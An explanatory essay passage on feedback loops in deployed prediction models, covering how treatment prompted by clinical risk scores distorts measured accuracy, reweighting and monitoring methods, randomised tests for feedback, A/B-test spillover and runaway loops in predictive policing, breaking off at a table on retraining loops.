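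Exogenous drift changed the fitted relation between X and Y even though every cause still had its old effect. The researchers estimated that relation with a simple model, and fitting it to a different mix of cases probably gave a different result. An apparent change in P(Y given X) may therefore result from a change in P(X).

The simulations also show that drift can have little effect on accuracy. In one of the three causal graphs, the outcome caused some of the inputs, and target drift barely reduced accuracy as long as the outcome still affected those inputs in the usual way. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the link from the outcome to one of them.

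Even correctly identifying the type of drift would not show whether the model caused it. The taxonomy classifies drift by which part of the data-generating process changed, and the model's output can change the same parts as outside events. Users who leave after bad recommendations change the mix of users, as an ageing population does. When doctors begin to act on a risk score, the score becomes a new cause of the outcome, which is the same kind of structural drift that a new tax can produce.

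### When a prediction triggers treatment

Accuracy monitors can also mislead when people act on the predictions, as clinicians did with the sepsis warnings. Suppose a hospital model correctly assigns a 30 percent risk to each of 1,000 flagged patients. Doctors treat 800 of them, chosen at random, and treatment halves the risk. The bad outcome occurs in 120 of the treated patients and 60 of the 200 untreated patients, for a total of 180, or 18 percent. Comparing this with the predicted 30 percent makes the model look badly overconfident, and the CUSUM chart described earlier would raise an alarm after about 230 flagged patients.

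An overconfident model could also produce the same 18 percent, if the untreated risk were 18 percent and the treatment had no effect. If doctors choose whom to treat at random, comparing treated with untreated patients separates the two explanations. The rates are 15 percent for treated and 30 percent for untreated patients if the treatment works, and 18 percent in both groups if the model is overconfident.

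In their review of intensive-care models, Balcarcel and colleagues describe the model in the first case as a "victim of its own success". They say that models paired with the most effective treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy after launch, which may lead clinicians to distrust or abandon a useful model. They recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If adherence is high, poor measured accuracy could be a sign of success. But high adherence alone can't establish this, because clinicians could also be following a bad model and giving a useless treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting on medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model may affect its measured performance.

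Treatment can distort comparisons between groups in the same way. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) observes that if one subgroup systematically receives an effective treatment, a well-calibrated model may appear to overestimate that subgroup's risk. An auditor could mistake this for unfairness in the model. The paper proposes comparing predictions with the outcomes patients would have had under a reference condition, such as no treatment. For treated patients, the auditor has to estimate those outcomes because they can't be observed.

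Ranking measures such as the AUC can also get worse when a model helps patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose half of all patients have a 10 percent risk and half have a 50 percent risk. A model that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 0.74. If doctors then treat the high-risk group and halve its risk to 25 percent, the AUC falls to 0.63, while the overall rate of bad outcomes drops from 30 to 17.5 percent.

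van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm. In their simplest setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the model directs treatment to those at high risk of a bad outcome. If nobody received the treatment before, a lower AUC means that deployment helped and a higher one means that it did harm. If everyone received it before, the reading reverses. An owner therefore can't interpret the change without knowing the earlier treatment policy.

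They also proved that if a model is well calibrated on records from before launch and remains so once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes and is useless for those decisions. If a model is meant to prevent something, steady calibration is therefore a reason to ask whether anyone is acting on its predictions.

### Recovering the untreated risk

The hospital can estimate the untreated risk by reweighting the untreated patients. In the example, each flagged patient had a 20 percent chance of no treatment, so each untreated patient represents 1/0.2, or five, flagged patients. The 60 bad outcomes among the untreated patients therefore represent 300 in the full group of 1,000, which gives the correct risk of 30 percent.

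A simple average over the 200 untreated patients would have given the same answer, because everyone had the same chance of treatment. Doctors usually treat sicker patients more often, however, and then the weights matter. Suppose that the flagged patients consist of two groups of 500:

| | Sicker group | Healthier group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of no treatment | 10% | 30% | 20% |
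| Untreated patients | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Bad outcomes among them | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Weight per patient | 10 | 3.33 | |
| Reweighted bad outcomes | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The simple average is 25 percent (50/200) because the untreated patients are mostly from the healthier group. Reweighting gives 30 percent (300/1,000). *Prediction Under Interventions* applies the same idea to treatment that can start at any time during follow-up. To assess predictions for patients who never receive treatment, the analyst stops counting each patient's record when treatment begins and gives more weight to similar patients who remain untreated.

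Reweighting depends on the same two assumptions as reject inference: positivity (every patient had some chance of either action) and conditional exchangeability (no unrecorded reason for treatment also predicts the outcome). Suppose doctors skip treatment for 200 patients because the patients look well, but don't record that reason. If these patients have a 20 percent risk, reweighting gives 20 percent for the whole group, and a sound model again appears to overstate risk. The hospital can't detect this error from its records.

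The first assumption is less likely to hold when doctors trust the model. If they treat 80 percent of 1,000 flagged patients, the estimate from the other 200 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If they treat 99 percent, only 10 untreated patients remain, each with a weight of 100, and the margin of error is nearly 30 points. Those few are also more likely to have gone untreated for a special reason, such as refusing treatment, which makes the second assumption less likely to hold. Doctors tend to trust a more accurate model more, so its owner may find it harder to verify that it is still accurate.

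*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) uses a regression-discontinuity design for strict cut-offs, which rule out reweighting. If the cut-off is 30 percent, patients with predicted risks of 29.9 and 30.1 percent are nearly alike, but only those at 30.1 percent trigger the intervention. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off therefore estimates the intervention's effect on patients near it, but not on those far above it. The method is harder to use if the hospital keeps updating the model, because one patient's outcome can then affect how later patients are treated. Updates can also help, because a moving cut-off means that similar patients near it receive different treatment.

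### Comparing ways to monitor a model in use

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several CUSUM monitors in simulations. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment. Clinicians see both predictions and decide whether to give the patient an appointment. The researchers considered three criteria for raising an alarm.

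| Criterion | When the alarm should sound | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The share of correct "will return" or "won't return" predictions falls below a set level | Can miss a decline in one group of patients |
| Accuracy by subgroup | The same happens within a group chosen in advance | Loses power if the decline affects a different group |
| Over-confidence | Predictions for any group are more extreme than the true risks | Harder to interpret, and may react to faults that were present at launch |

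Under the third criterion, a prediction of 80 percent is over-confident if the true risk is 70 percent, and so is a prediction of 20 percent if the true risk is 30 percent. Only the first two criteria require reweighting and therefore positivity.

The researchers tested each criterion on two sources of data. In the observational version, clinicians closely followed the model. In the randomised version, chance decided who got an appointment, with known probabilities that still favoured the recommended option, but less strongly. A naive monitor applied the first criterion to the observed outcomes without correcting for treatment. At time 500 in a stream of 4,000 patients, the researchers raised the true risks for some or all patients, which made the model less accurate. They ran twelve variations, which differed in the size of the change, the patients affected and whether the change applied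 to outcomes with or without an appointment.

The naive monitor's speed was inconsistent. It was the fastest of all when risks changed for the whole population, but partly because the share of correct "will return" predictions had already dropped substantially when clinicians began to act on the model. That earlier drop had brought the monitor closer to an alarm before the risks changed. In other variations, it was among the slowest.

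Among the corrected monitors, the over-confidence criterion detected changes most reliably, and its advantage was largest when the change was small or affected few patients. Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, because randomisation gave appointments to more people. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without an appointment, because the observational data already contained more patients without appointments. Randomisation helped the two criteria that use weights more than it helped the over-confidence criterion, because it made the weights less extreme.

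Given these results, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the over-confidence criterion with ordinary observational data in their example. The hospital would not have to randomise treatment or estimate propensities, but it would still have to assume that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their choices. The simulations did not test what happens if that assumption fails.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied hospitals that monitor only untreated patients. They track how often patients with the same predicted risk have the bad outcome, rather than an overall error rate. This works without propensities if either conditional exchangeability holds or the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment stays constant. Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent really have that risk, but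 the rate among the untreated ones is only 22 percent because doctors pick sicker patients for treatment. If the untreated rate later rises to 32 percent and the bias is still 8 points, the true risk has risen to 40 percent.

The bias may change, because clinicians who suspect that a model is failing may start to rely more on their own judgment. In a simulation where this shift coincided with the model's decline, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30 percent. Too much trust in the model also caused problems when risks changed most for patients with a predicted risk above 50 percent. Clinicians treated nearly all of these patients, so the monitor took much longer to raise an alarm because the patients who could have revealed the change were no longer in the untreated group. When the change was just as large among low-risk patients, trust had little effect on the delay.

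Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a continually retrained model than for a fixed one. After a smaller change, the retrained model triggered an alarm less than half the time, often because it had recovered before enough evidence accumulated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues saw a similar contrast in hospital records for a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The fixed version triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

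## Randomised tests for feedback

A monitor can detect a change in the data, but to find out whether the model caused it, the model's owner has to see what happens when the outputs are different. The most direct way is to change some outputs by a rule unrelated to the cases, such as a random number generator, and check whether the data change in response. Researchers have published three tests of this kind, which suit different types of loop.

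| Test | How the owner changes the outputs | Loop it can detect | What the owner compares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | Adds a small random number to each prediction | Feature loop | The next raw predictions |
| Checkerboard test | Replaces predictions with a pattern that flips at intervals | Sampling loop | The mix of cases that arrive |
| Coin-flip test (OPAB) | Assigns each prediction at random | Outcome loop | The outcomes |

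### Why noise works where correlation fails

Suppose a search engine scores every page daily for how likely it is to be news, using log-odds, where 0 means a 50 percent chance. The scores have a standard deviation of 2 across pages, but among pages with the same score today, tomorrow's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Today's and tomorrow's scores then have a correlation of about 0.97, which can happen without any feedback.

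Fitting a line through the two days' scores doesn't show how much of the slope comes from feedback. Without feedback, tomorrow's score might rise by 0.97 for each extra point today, and feedback might increase that to 1.02, but the owner would see only the 1.02.

Random noise is unrelated to a page's content, its past clicks or the day's events. If pages that received positive noise today have higher raw scores tomorrow than pages that received negative noise, and the gap is too large to be chance, the published scores must have caused it. The owner doesn't need to know how the scores caused the gap, so the test can detect loops that are missing from the owner's drawing, such as one that runs through another team's use of the scores.

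### The noise test

Wager and colleagues chose noise over a holdout because live models are often so deeply built into other software that nobody knows what the system should do with the model turned off. Their test keeps the model running. For each case, the owner computes the raw prediction, draws a random number, publishes the sum, and later records the next raw prediction. The estimated feedback slope is

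slope = covariance(next raw prediction, noise) / variance(noise).

Suppose the noise is +0.1 for half the pages and −0.1 for the other half. If the next raw predictions average −1.20 for the first half and −1.21 for the second, a 0.2 difference in noise has produced a 0.01 difference in predictions, so the slope is 0.05. With this slope, a page that would score 1.00 without feedback settles at about 1.05. With a slope of 0.5 it would settle at 2.00, and with a slope of 1 or more it would never settle.

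The standard error of the estimate is

standard error = s / (σ × √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the next raw prediction, σ is that of the noise, and n is the number of cases. With s = 2, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.063. A true slope of 0.05 is smaller than that, and the owner would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.

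Most of that variation, however, comes from lasting differences between pages, which the owner can remove by fitting a curve that predicts the next score from today's raw score. The owner subtracts the fitted value from the next score and relates only the remainder to the noise. The remainder has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error falls to 0.016. The slope of 0.05 is now more than three standard errors from zero, and the chance of detecting it is nearly 90 percent. Without this step, the owner would need 1.6 million cases or four times as much noise to reach the same precision.

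Feedback can be nonlinear. If the engine features every page with a score above 0, for example, feedback may jump at that point. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a page with a raw score of −0.05 has a 31 percent chance of ending up above 0, so the owner can compare similar pages that did and didn't cross. Wager and colleagues fit a smooth curve with a jump at a point the owner specifies. A page with a raw score of −2 will almost never cross, so the owner can't learn from the test what would happen if the engine featured it.

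The test also can't measure an effect that is the same for every case. If publishing scores raises every page's next score by 0.1, pages with positive noise and pages with negative noise rise equally. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero by convention. The fitted curve therefore shows how much more feedback a score of 0.7 produces than a score of 0.6, but not the total effect of publishing scores compared with publishing none.

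Their pilot study used a real classifier from a search engine, but they added the feedback themselves. They took about 100,000 records from the system's logs, fitted the classifier to half of them and simulated five time periods with the other half. They created the feedback with about six rules, each of which raised a certain input by a random amount in the next period if that input was high and the published prediction was above 0. The test recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though these rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. In separate simulations with 100,000 pairs of predictions, it also accurately fitted six different feedback curves, including a flat one for no feedback. These results show that the test can work at a realistic scale, but not that the search engine had a feedback loop.

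One of the paper's reviewers objected that the pilot didn't report the natural variation in predictions, so readers couldn't judge whether noise of 0.1 was small. Wager and colleagues replied that the company had refused to release more detail because spammers could exploit it. They also described the problem more fully. Human raters label 100,000 pairs of searches and advertisements once, and a classifier learns which pairs are "shoppy". Another team then wants to show seller ratings beside shoppy advertisements. The ratings attract clicks, which are one of the classifier's inputs, so the advertisements look even shoppier to the classifier. Since nobody collects new labels, the company can't monitor accuracy, but it can run the noise test, which uses only the old prediction, the noise and the new prediction.

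### The checkerboard test

The noise test follows individual cases, so it can't detect a loop that changes which cases arrive. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed the checkerboard test for that purpose. It has three stages:

1. The owner divides the range of one input into bands and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, regardless of the model. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, the predictions swap.
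2. For each trial and each class, the owner compares the first cases with the last ones and calculates how the shares of correctly and incorrectly predicted cases changed.
3. A statistical test compares the changes for correct predictions with those for incorrect ones. A clear difference counts as a detection.

Suppose a lender predicts repayment for low-income applicants and default for high-income ones, then swaps the predictions after every 1,000 applications. If approving reliable low-income borrowers attracts more people like them, their share of applications should grow in the batches that favour them but not in the others. A new factory could also change the mix of applicants, but that change wouldn't reverse each time the predictions were swapped.

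In most of the simulations, the researchers used 100,000 cases, with trials of 1,000 cases and a window of 100 cases at each end of a trial. They ran each setting 50 times. The strength of a loop is how much one prediction changes the weight that determines how often similar cases appear.

| Loop strength | Detected: self-defeating loop | Detected: self-fulfilling loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
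| 0 (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

In the first row, 10 percent of runs without a loop produced a false alarm in both columns. That rate should be at most about 2 percent, because the researchers set the significance level at 1 percent and the test runs once per class. Across all the experiments, the observed rate ranged from 0 to 20 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these rates low, but they matter when loops are uncommon. If 10 of 100 systems have a loop, a test that detects 95 percent of loops and has a 20 percent false-alarm rate will flag about 9 or 10 systems with a loop and 18 without one. An owner can measure the false-alarm rate beforehand by applying the second and third stages to old records, with checkerboard predictions that nobody ever saw, because any detection there must be false.

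In the simulations, sudden outside changes reduced detection substantially only when they came more often than the predictions swapped, and gradual changes had little effect. But because the swaps follow a regular pattern, outside changes can look like a feedback loop if they move cases from one band to another within a trial. An owner should therefore avoid a trial length that matches a natural cycle, such as a week. Longer trials give a loop more time to develop but also leave more time for outside changes.

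Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried two ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM, on streams with a loop but no external drift. They paired each detector with a simple classifier that predicted class 1 for every case with a positive input. ADWIN detected all but the weakest loop and did better than the checkerboard test. DDM missed every loop because it responds to rising error rates, and these loops made the classifier more accurate. ADWIN can't replace the checkerboard test, since it would also raise an alarm for external drift. An owner could use ADWIN as a simple first alarm and then run an intervention to find the cause.

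No public dataset has a confirmed loop of this kind, so the researchers added artificial loops to three real datasets. The checkerboard test detected nearly all the loops except the weakest in the water-quality and loan datasets. In the credit-card dataset, it detected no loops of any strength. Only 0.172 percent of the credit-card transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, about 84 percent of windows of 100 transactions would contain no fraud, leaving the test almost nothing to compare. The same problem would affect many fraud and rare-disease models.

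### The coin-flip test

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The system's owner gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by a virtual coin flip, waits for the outcomes, and compares the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test. The predictions are random because a good model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

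An owner can run the test while collecting the first labels, before training any model. But the random predictions must lead to the same actions as real ones. For example, if doctors know that a risk score is random, they will ignore it, and the test will miss an effect that a trusted score would have.

Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If the outcome rates under the two predictions are a and b,

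N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5 percent level. Suppose 20 percent of borrowers default after a low-risk prediction and 25 percent after a high-risk one, because the high-risk group pays more interest. Then a + b = 0.45 and a − b = −0.05, so N = 3.841 × 0.6975/0.005, or about 536 per group.

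A sample of 536 borrowers per group is too small for a reliable test. The derivation finds the N at which the chi-squared statistic just reaches 3.841 if every outcome count equals its average. At that size, the result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 5 percentage points. The true difference is also 5 points, so random variation puts the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. The test therefore detects the effect only about half the time, which is a power of about 50 percent. The usual target of 80 percent requires about 1,090 borrowers per group.

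| Outcome rates | N from the formula (about 50% power) | N for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 144 | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 536 | 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | 3,190 | 6,510 |
| 20% and 21% | 12,520 | 25,580 |

For a given number of cases, some effects are therefore too small to find. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of outcome rates that produce such effects. Their formula sets the boundary of each region, and effects just outside it still go undetected nearly half the time. An owner who finds no significant difference should report the range of effects consistent with the data. If the default rates are 20 and 21 percent with 1,000 borrowers in each group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a 2.5-point reduction to a 4.5-point increase, which does not rule out a substantial loop.

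In some settings only wrong predictions change outcomes. Suppose half of all applicants would repay if the lender predicted correctly for everyone, and a wrong prediction reverses the result one time in ten. Coin-flip predictions then produce repayment rates of 45 percent among applicants predicted to default and 55 percent among those predicted to repay, and a version of the formula for this case gives 192 applicants per group. The gap is large because coin flips are wrong half the time. A model that is wrong for 5 percent of applicants would change only 0.5 percent of outcomes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of deploying an accurate model.

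The test compares overall rates, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a high-risk label raises defaults by 5 points among one half of borrowers and lowers them by 5 points among the other half, the overall default rates match and the test detects no effect. A negative result therefore doesn't establish that predictions have no effect on outcomes, though a positive result is good evidence that they do. An owner can test subgroups chosen in advance, but this requires a larger sample.

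Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to the Open Bandit Dataset from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. For some visitors, the site randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers dropped the centre position and treated left and right as the two predictions and clicks as outcomes. They found a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

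Position had a tiny effect in the men's section, where its correlation with clicks was 0.004. The researchers drew repeated random samples and detected the effect in 9 percent of them at N = 10,000 and 52 percent at N = 100,000. The second figure is about what the formula gives for an effect of this size. They used the women's section to measure false alarms, which occurred in at most 4.2 percent of samples, though a p-value of 0.87 doesn't prove that position had no effect there. Detection improved when they discarded most of the displays without a click so that clicks made up half of each sample, but the shop would still have to collect just as many displays to get those clicks.

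A model often chooses an item's position on a page, but that position isn't really a prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a similar quantity, the change in consumption when a platform swaps its first two items, as a lower bound on how much the platform can steer its users. The case study is best read as a measurement of this kind on real data, though the effect was too small to matter much.

### Spillover between cases

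All three tests can mislead if changing the output for one case affects another. Suppose two pages compete for a single featured position. Noise lifts one above the other, and the higher page gains clicks that the other would have received. In the noise test, the resulting gap in clicks looks like feedback. But if every score rose by the same amount, the same page would keep the position and clicks would not change. The estimated slope therefore reflects competition between pages and overstates the effect of a general rise in scores.

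Spillover can also hide an effect. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users. The platform randomly assigned whole countries to the existing algorithm or to one that promoted recent content. Among countries that kept the existing algorithm, users engaged more with recent content where viewing before the experiment had overlapped more with viewing in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues conclude that both algorithms learned from the same pool of data, so clicks from treated countries changed the recommendations elsewhere. If, for example, the new algorithm raises consumption of recent content by 8 points in its own group and by 3 points in the other, the experiment shows a difference of only 5 points.

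In some cases the comparison even favours the wrong algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analysed a "greedy" algorithm, which always recommends the item with the best record so far. On its own, it may drop a good video after a few unlucky showings and never try it again. When the two algorithms in an experiment share data, the competing algorithm keeps trying that video, and the greedy one learns from the results without making the risky recommendations itself. It can therefore win the experiment and then do badly when the platform deploys it to everyone. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's total loss, compared with always showing the best item, grows in proportion to the number of recommendations when it runs alone but stays constant when it shares data.

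One suggested check is for platforms that introduce a new algorithm in stages. If overall performance gets worse as more users receive the algorithm that appeared to win the randomised test, that algorithm is probably the worse one. For example, a platform's owner should be suspicious if the click rate for all users drops from 5.0 to 4.6 percent as the apparent winner's share of traffic increases from 10 to 50 percent.

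Several experimental designs reduce spillover. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes one that estimates how likely each record was to come from the treatment or control group and weights the training data accordingly.

| Design | How it limits spillover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Less data can weaken the algorithms unequally |
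| Groups of similar users | Users who influence each other's recommendations get the same algorithm | Fewer independent units, and some leakage between groups |
| Separate users and items | Each group sees only its own items | A smaller catalogue for everyone |
| Alternating periods | All users get the same algorithm at any one time | Effects carry over, and outside conditions change |
| Weighted training | Each algorithm gives less weight to records it was unlikely to produce | The probabilities may be hard to estimate |

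Brennan and colleagues point out that an experiment comparing two algorithms should break only the feedback loop between them. It should preserve the loop within each algorithm, because that loop's effects are part of what the owner wants to measure.

### Slow loops and settled loops

A test can miss a real loop if it ends too soon. The noise test usually compares one prediction with the next, but a page's reputation might take a month to change. Some of the paper's reviewers raised this point, and Wager and colleagues replied that the method requires only a past prediction, its noise and a current prediction, whatever the dates. An owner can therefore relate Monday's noise to scores four weeks later, although other influences will have added variation by then. The coin-flip test has to wait for outcomes, and analysing only the early ones could mislead if the prediction affects when people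 default but not whether they do.

The noise test also requires the model to stay fixed between the two predictions. If the owner retrains on data that the noise has influenced, the effect spreads to every case that the new model scores. Comparing cases with positive and negative noise won't reveal this effect, because both groups get their scores from the same altered model. Loops that run through new model versions need separate checks.

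A loop that has already settled causes a different problem. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested what happens when some cases keep their normal predictions during a checkerboard test. With the classifier that predicts class 1 for every positive input, the loop soon reached a state in which nearly all cases with positive inputs belonged to class 1, and the mix of cases then stopped changing.

| Share of cases left with the classifier | Loops detected, wide bands | Loops detected, narrow bands |
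|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

Narrow bands helped at 25 percent because they always gave some positive cases the opposite prediction, which slowed the move to a settled state. But when the cases produced by a loop varied more, narrow bands reduced detection because many of the new cases fell into a neighbouring band with the opposite prediction. The researchers suggest starting with checkerboard predictions for everyone and phasing in the model, but they did not test this.

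The noise test can still work on a settled loop, because each random change moves a score away from its settled value. It fails if small changes no longer have any effect. For example, when the engine already features a page with a score of 3, a little noise won't change the page's position, even if being featured made its score so high.

### Deliberately wrong predictions

The tests differ greatly in how many decisions they reverse. Suppose 100,000 loan applicants have scores with a standard deviation of 2, centred on the lender's cut-off. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reverses the decision for about 1,600 of them, all close to the cut-off, where the model was least certain. A checkerboard or coin-flip test ignores the scores, so it reverses about 50,000 decisions, including some for applicants who will almost certainly default or repay.

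Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate misclassification may be infeasible or unethical. Hospitals can't randomly assign patients to palliative instead of curative care. They could add noise to a score that only affects the order in which nurses call patients, if a delay of an hour or two is harmless. An underpowered test is also hard to justify, because the participants bear the risk and the system's owner has only an even chance of learning anything. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too small to detect with an acceptable test, and no other method can detect it, deploying a model in that setting may be inappropriate.

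### When randomising is ruled out

If a score triggers an action at a strict cut-off, the owner can use the regression-discontinuity design described earlier for hospital models. *How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) applied it to a score that universities use to recommend writing courses. Students with higher scores got better grades, but grades did not jump detectably at the cut-off. The strong correlation is therefore not evidence that labelling students as needing remedial help changed their results.

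The choice of score matters when a system scores the same person repeatedly. Hospitals may recalculate a patient's risk many times a day, and some evaluations use the highest score of the stay. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that this can be misleading because an early alert leads to treatment that changes later scores. In his example, an alert lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points. Patients whose highest score is just below the cut-off have a risk of 35 percent. Feedback has changed which patients end up just above it, so their risk would have been 40 percent without the alert and is 36 percent with it. Comparing the two groups makes the alert appear to raise risk by 1 percentage point.

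The standard check for an unusual number of cases on one side of the cut-off finds nothing in this example, because treatment raises later scores for half the patients and lowers them for the other half. Restricting the analysis to patients closer to the cut-off doesn't help either. Hait shows that using the first score instead recovers the true effect, if early and late alerts work equally well and the analysis accounts for patients who cross the cut-off later.

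A cut-off can also affect people far from it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) examines a scholarship for pupils with high test scores. Among sixth-graders near the cut-off, receiving the scholarship appears to have improved later results, but the incentives created by the cut-off appear to have worsened them. An ordinary comparison of pupils just above and just below the cut-off captures only the first effect, because both groups faced the same incentives.

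Another method, which Fybish and Susnjak include in their review, trains a second model to predict outcomes from both the inputs and the first model's prediction. If the prediction still helps predict the outcome after accounting for the inputs, it may be influencing the outcome. This works only if the data can separate the prediction's effect from the effects of the inputs. When the first model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, any separation depends on assumptions about the shape of each effect.

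Outside investigators usually can't change a platform's outputs. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how investigators could use unexpected events instead. Suppose a jump in the price of Bitcoin led one user to watch many cryptocurrency videos last week, but this week she watches the same number as a second user, whose viewing has been steady. If the platform bases its recommendations on several weeks of viewing, it still recommends more cryptocurrency videos to her than to him. Any difference in what they watch next week then gives an estimate of the recommendations' effect.

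The estimate requires unexpected variation in both weeks. Last week's event makes the recommendations differ, and this week's variation produces users who watch the same amount despite their different histories. Cheng and colleagues prove that variation in only one week is generally not enough. They assume that older viewing affects next week's viewing only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the first user's binge gave her a lasting interest in cryptocurrency that this week's viewing doesn't reflect, the method would wrongly attribute that interest to the platform.

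## Loops that run through retraining

Randomised tests can miss a loop that runs through retraining, so the owner also needs to compare successive versions of the model. Each version may inherit the last version's errors and add to them. A model that no longer changes when retrained isn't necessarily good.

### Two police districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how an early error can persist or grow in a simple model of police patrols. Every day, a prediction system sends one officer to one of two districts. If the officer sees a crime, it goes into the record, which determines where later patrols go. In the first version of the model, crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

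In the model, an urn represents the record. It holds one ball per incident, red for district A and black for district B. A ball drawn at random determines which district the officer goes to. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer records a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but the record starts with 6 incidents in A and 4 in B. The table shows the expected record after 90 more incidents under three rules.

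| Rule | Expected record, A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol in proportion to the record | 60 to 40 | 60% |
| Always patrol the district with more incidents | 96 to 4 | 96% |
| Patrol in proportion, but weight each incident by 1/(probability of a patrol there) | 51 to 49, in weighted incidents | 51% |

Under proportional patrols, A gets 60 percent of the visits and therefore 60 percent of the new incidents, so its expected share stays at 60 percent. In any single run, the share fluctuates and then settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(6, 4) distribution. That value is between 30 and 86 percent in 95 percent of runs, and in about a quarter of runs B ends up with more than half of the record. A steady share is therefore not evidence that the system has learned the true crime rates.

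Weighting works because it cancels the effect of the patrols. With the record at 6 to 4, an incident in A counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and one in B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Both districts then gain weight at the same expected rate. This is propensity reweighting again, and it requires that each district has some chance of a patrol, so it can't correct the rule that always sends the officer to A. Ensign and colleagues use an equivalent method that discards incidents at random, more often in the district with more patrols.

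If crime rates differ, patrols assigned in proportion to recorded crime eventually concentrate in one district. Ensign and colleagues prove that when an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second district ends up with all the patrols. But on the average path of their urn model, starting from five recorded incidents in each district, the second district would reach 90 percent of patrols only after about 170 billion incidents. Patrols concentrate faster if crime rates differ more or if old records are dropped.

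The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each incident had a 1 percent chance of dropping out of the record each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area, which had 56.7 percent of the crime. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error, but according to the researchers' formula, the first area's share of patrols still settles at about 60 percent.

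Ensign and colleagues got similar results with PredPol, a commercial system that forecasts crime much as seismologists forecast aftershocks. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, PredPol's patrol shares varied widely and didn't settle at the right level. When the researchers discarded some incidents by their method, the shares stayed close to that level. In all these simulations, officers' observations and residents' reports tracked the true crime rate. The researchers acknowledge that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, so their correction might not work in practice. They show that the loop can happen, but they don't measure it in a real police force.

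### When the measured error falls

Some loops make each version look better than the last. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) mentions a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of $50,000, and in half of the next sales the buyer and seller agree on exactly the predicted price. The standard deviation of its errors on the new records is then about $35,000, although the model has learned nothing more about houses.

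Veprikov and colleagues simulated this process with linear models and 2,000 artificial records. They replaced true outcomes with random draws centred on the model's predictions, and retrained at intervals. Two settings controlled the loop. "Usage" is the probability of replacing an outcome in this way. "Adherence" multiplies the variance of the draws around the prediction, so, confusingly, an adherence of 0 means that people follow the predictions exactly. A rough rule for what happens each time the records turn over is

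new error variance = usage × adherence × old variance + (1 − usage) × original variance.

| Usage | Adherence | What the rule gives | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
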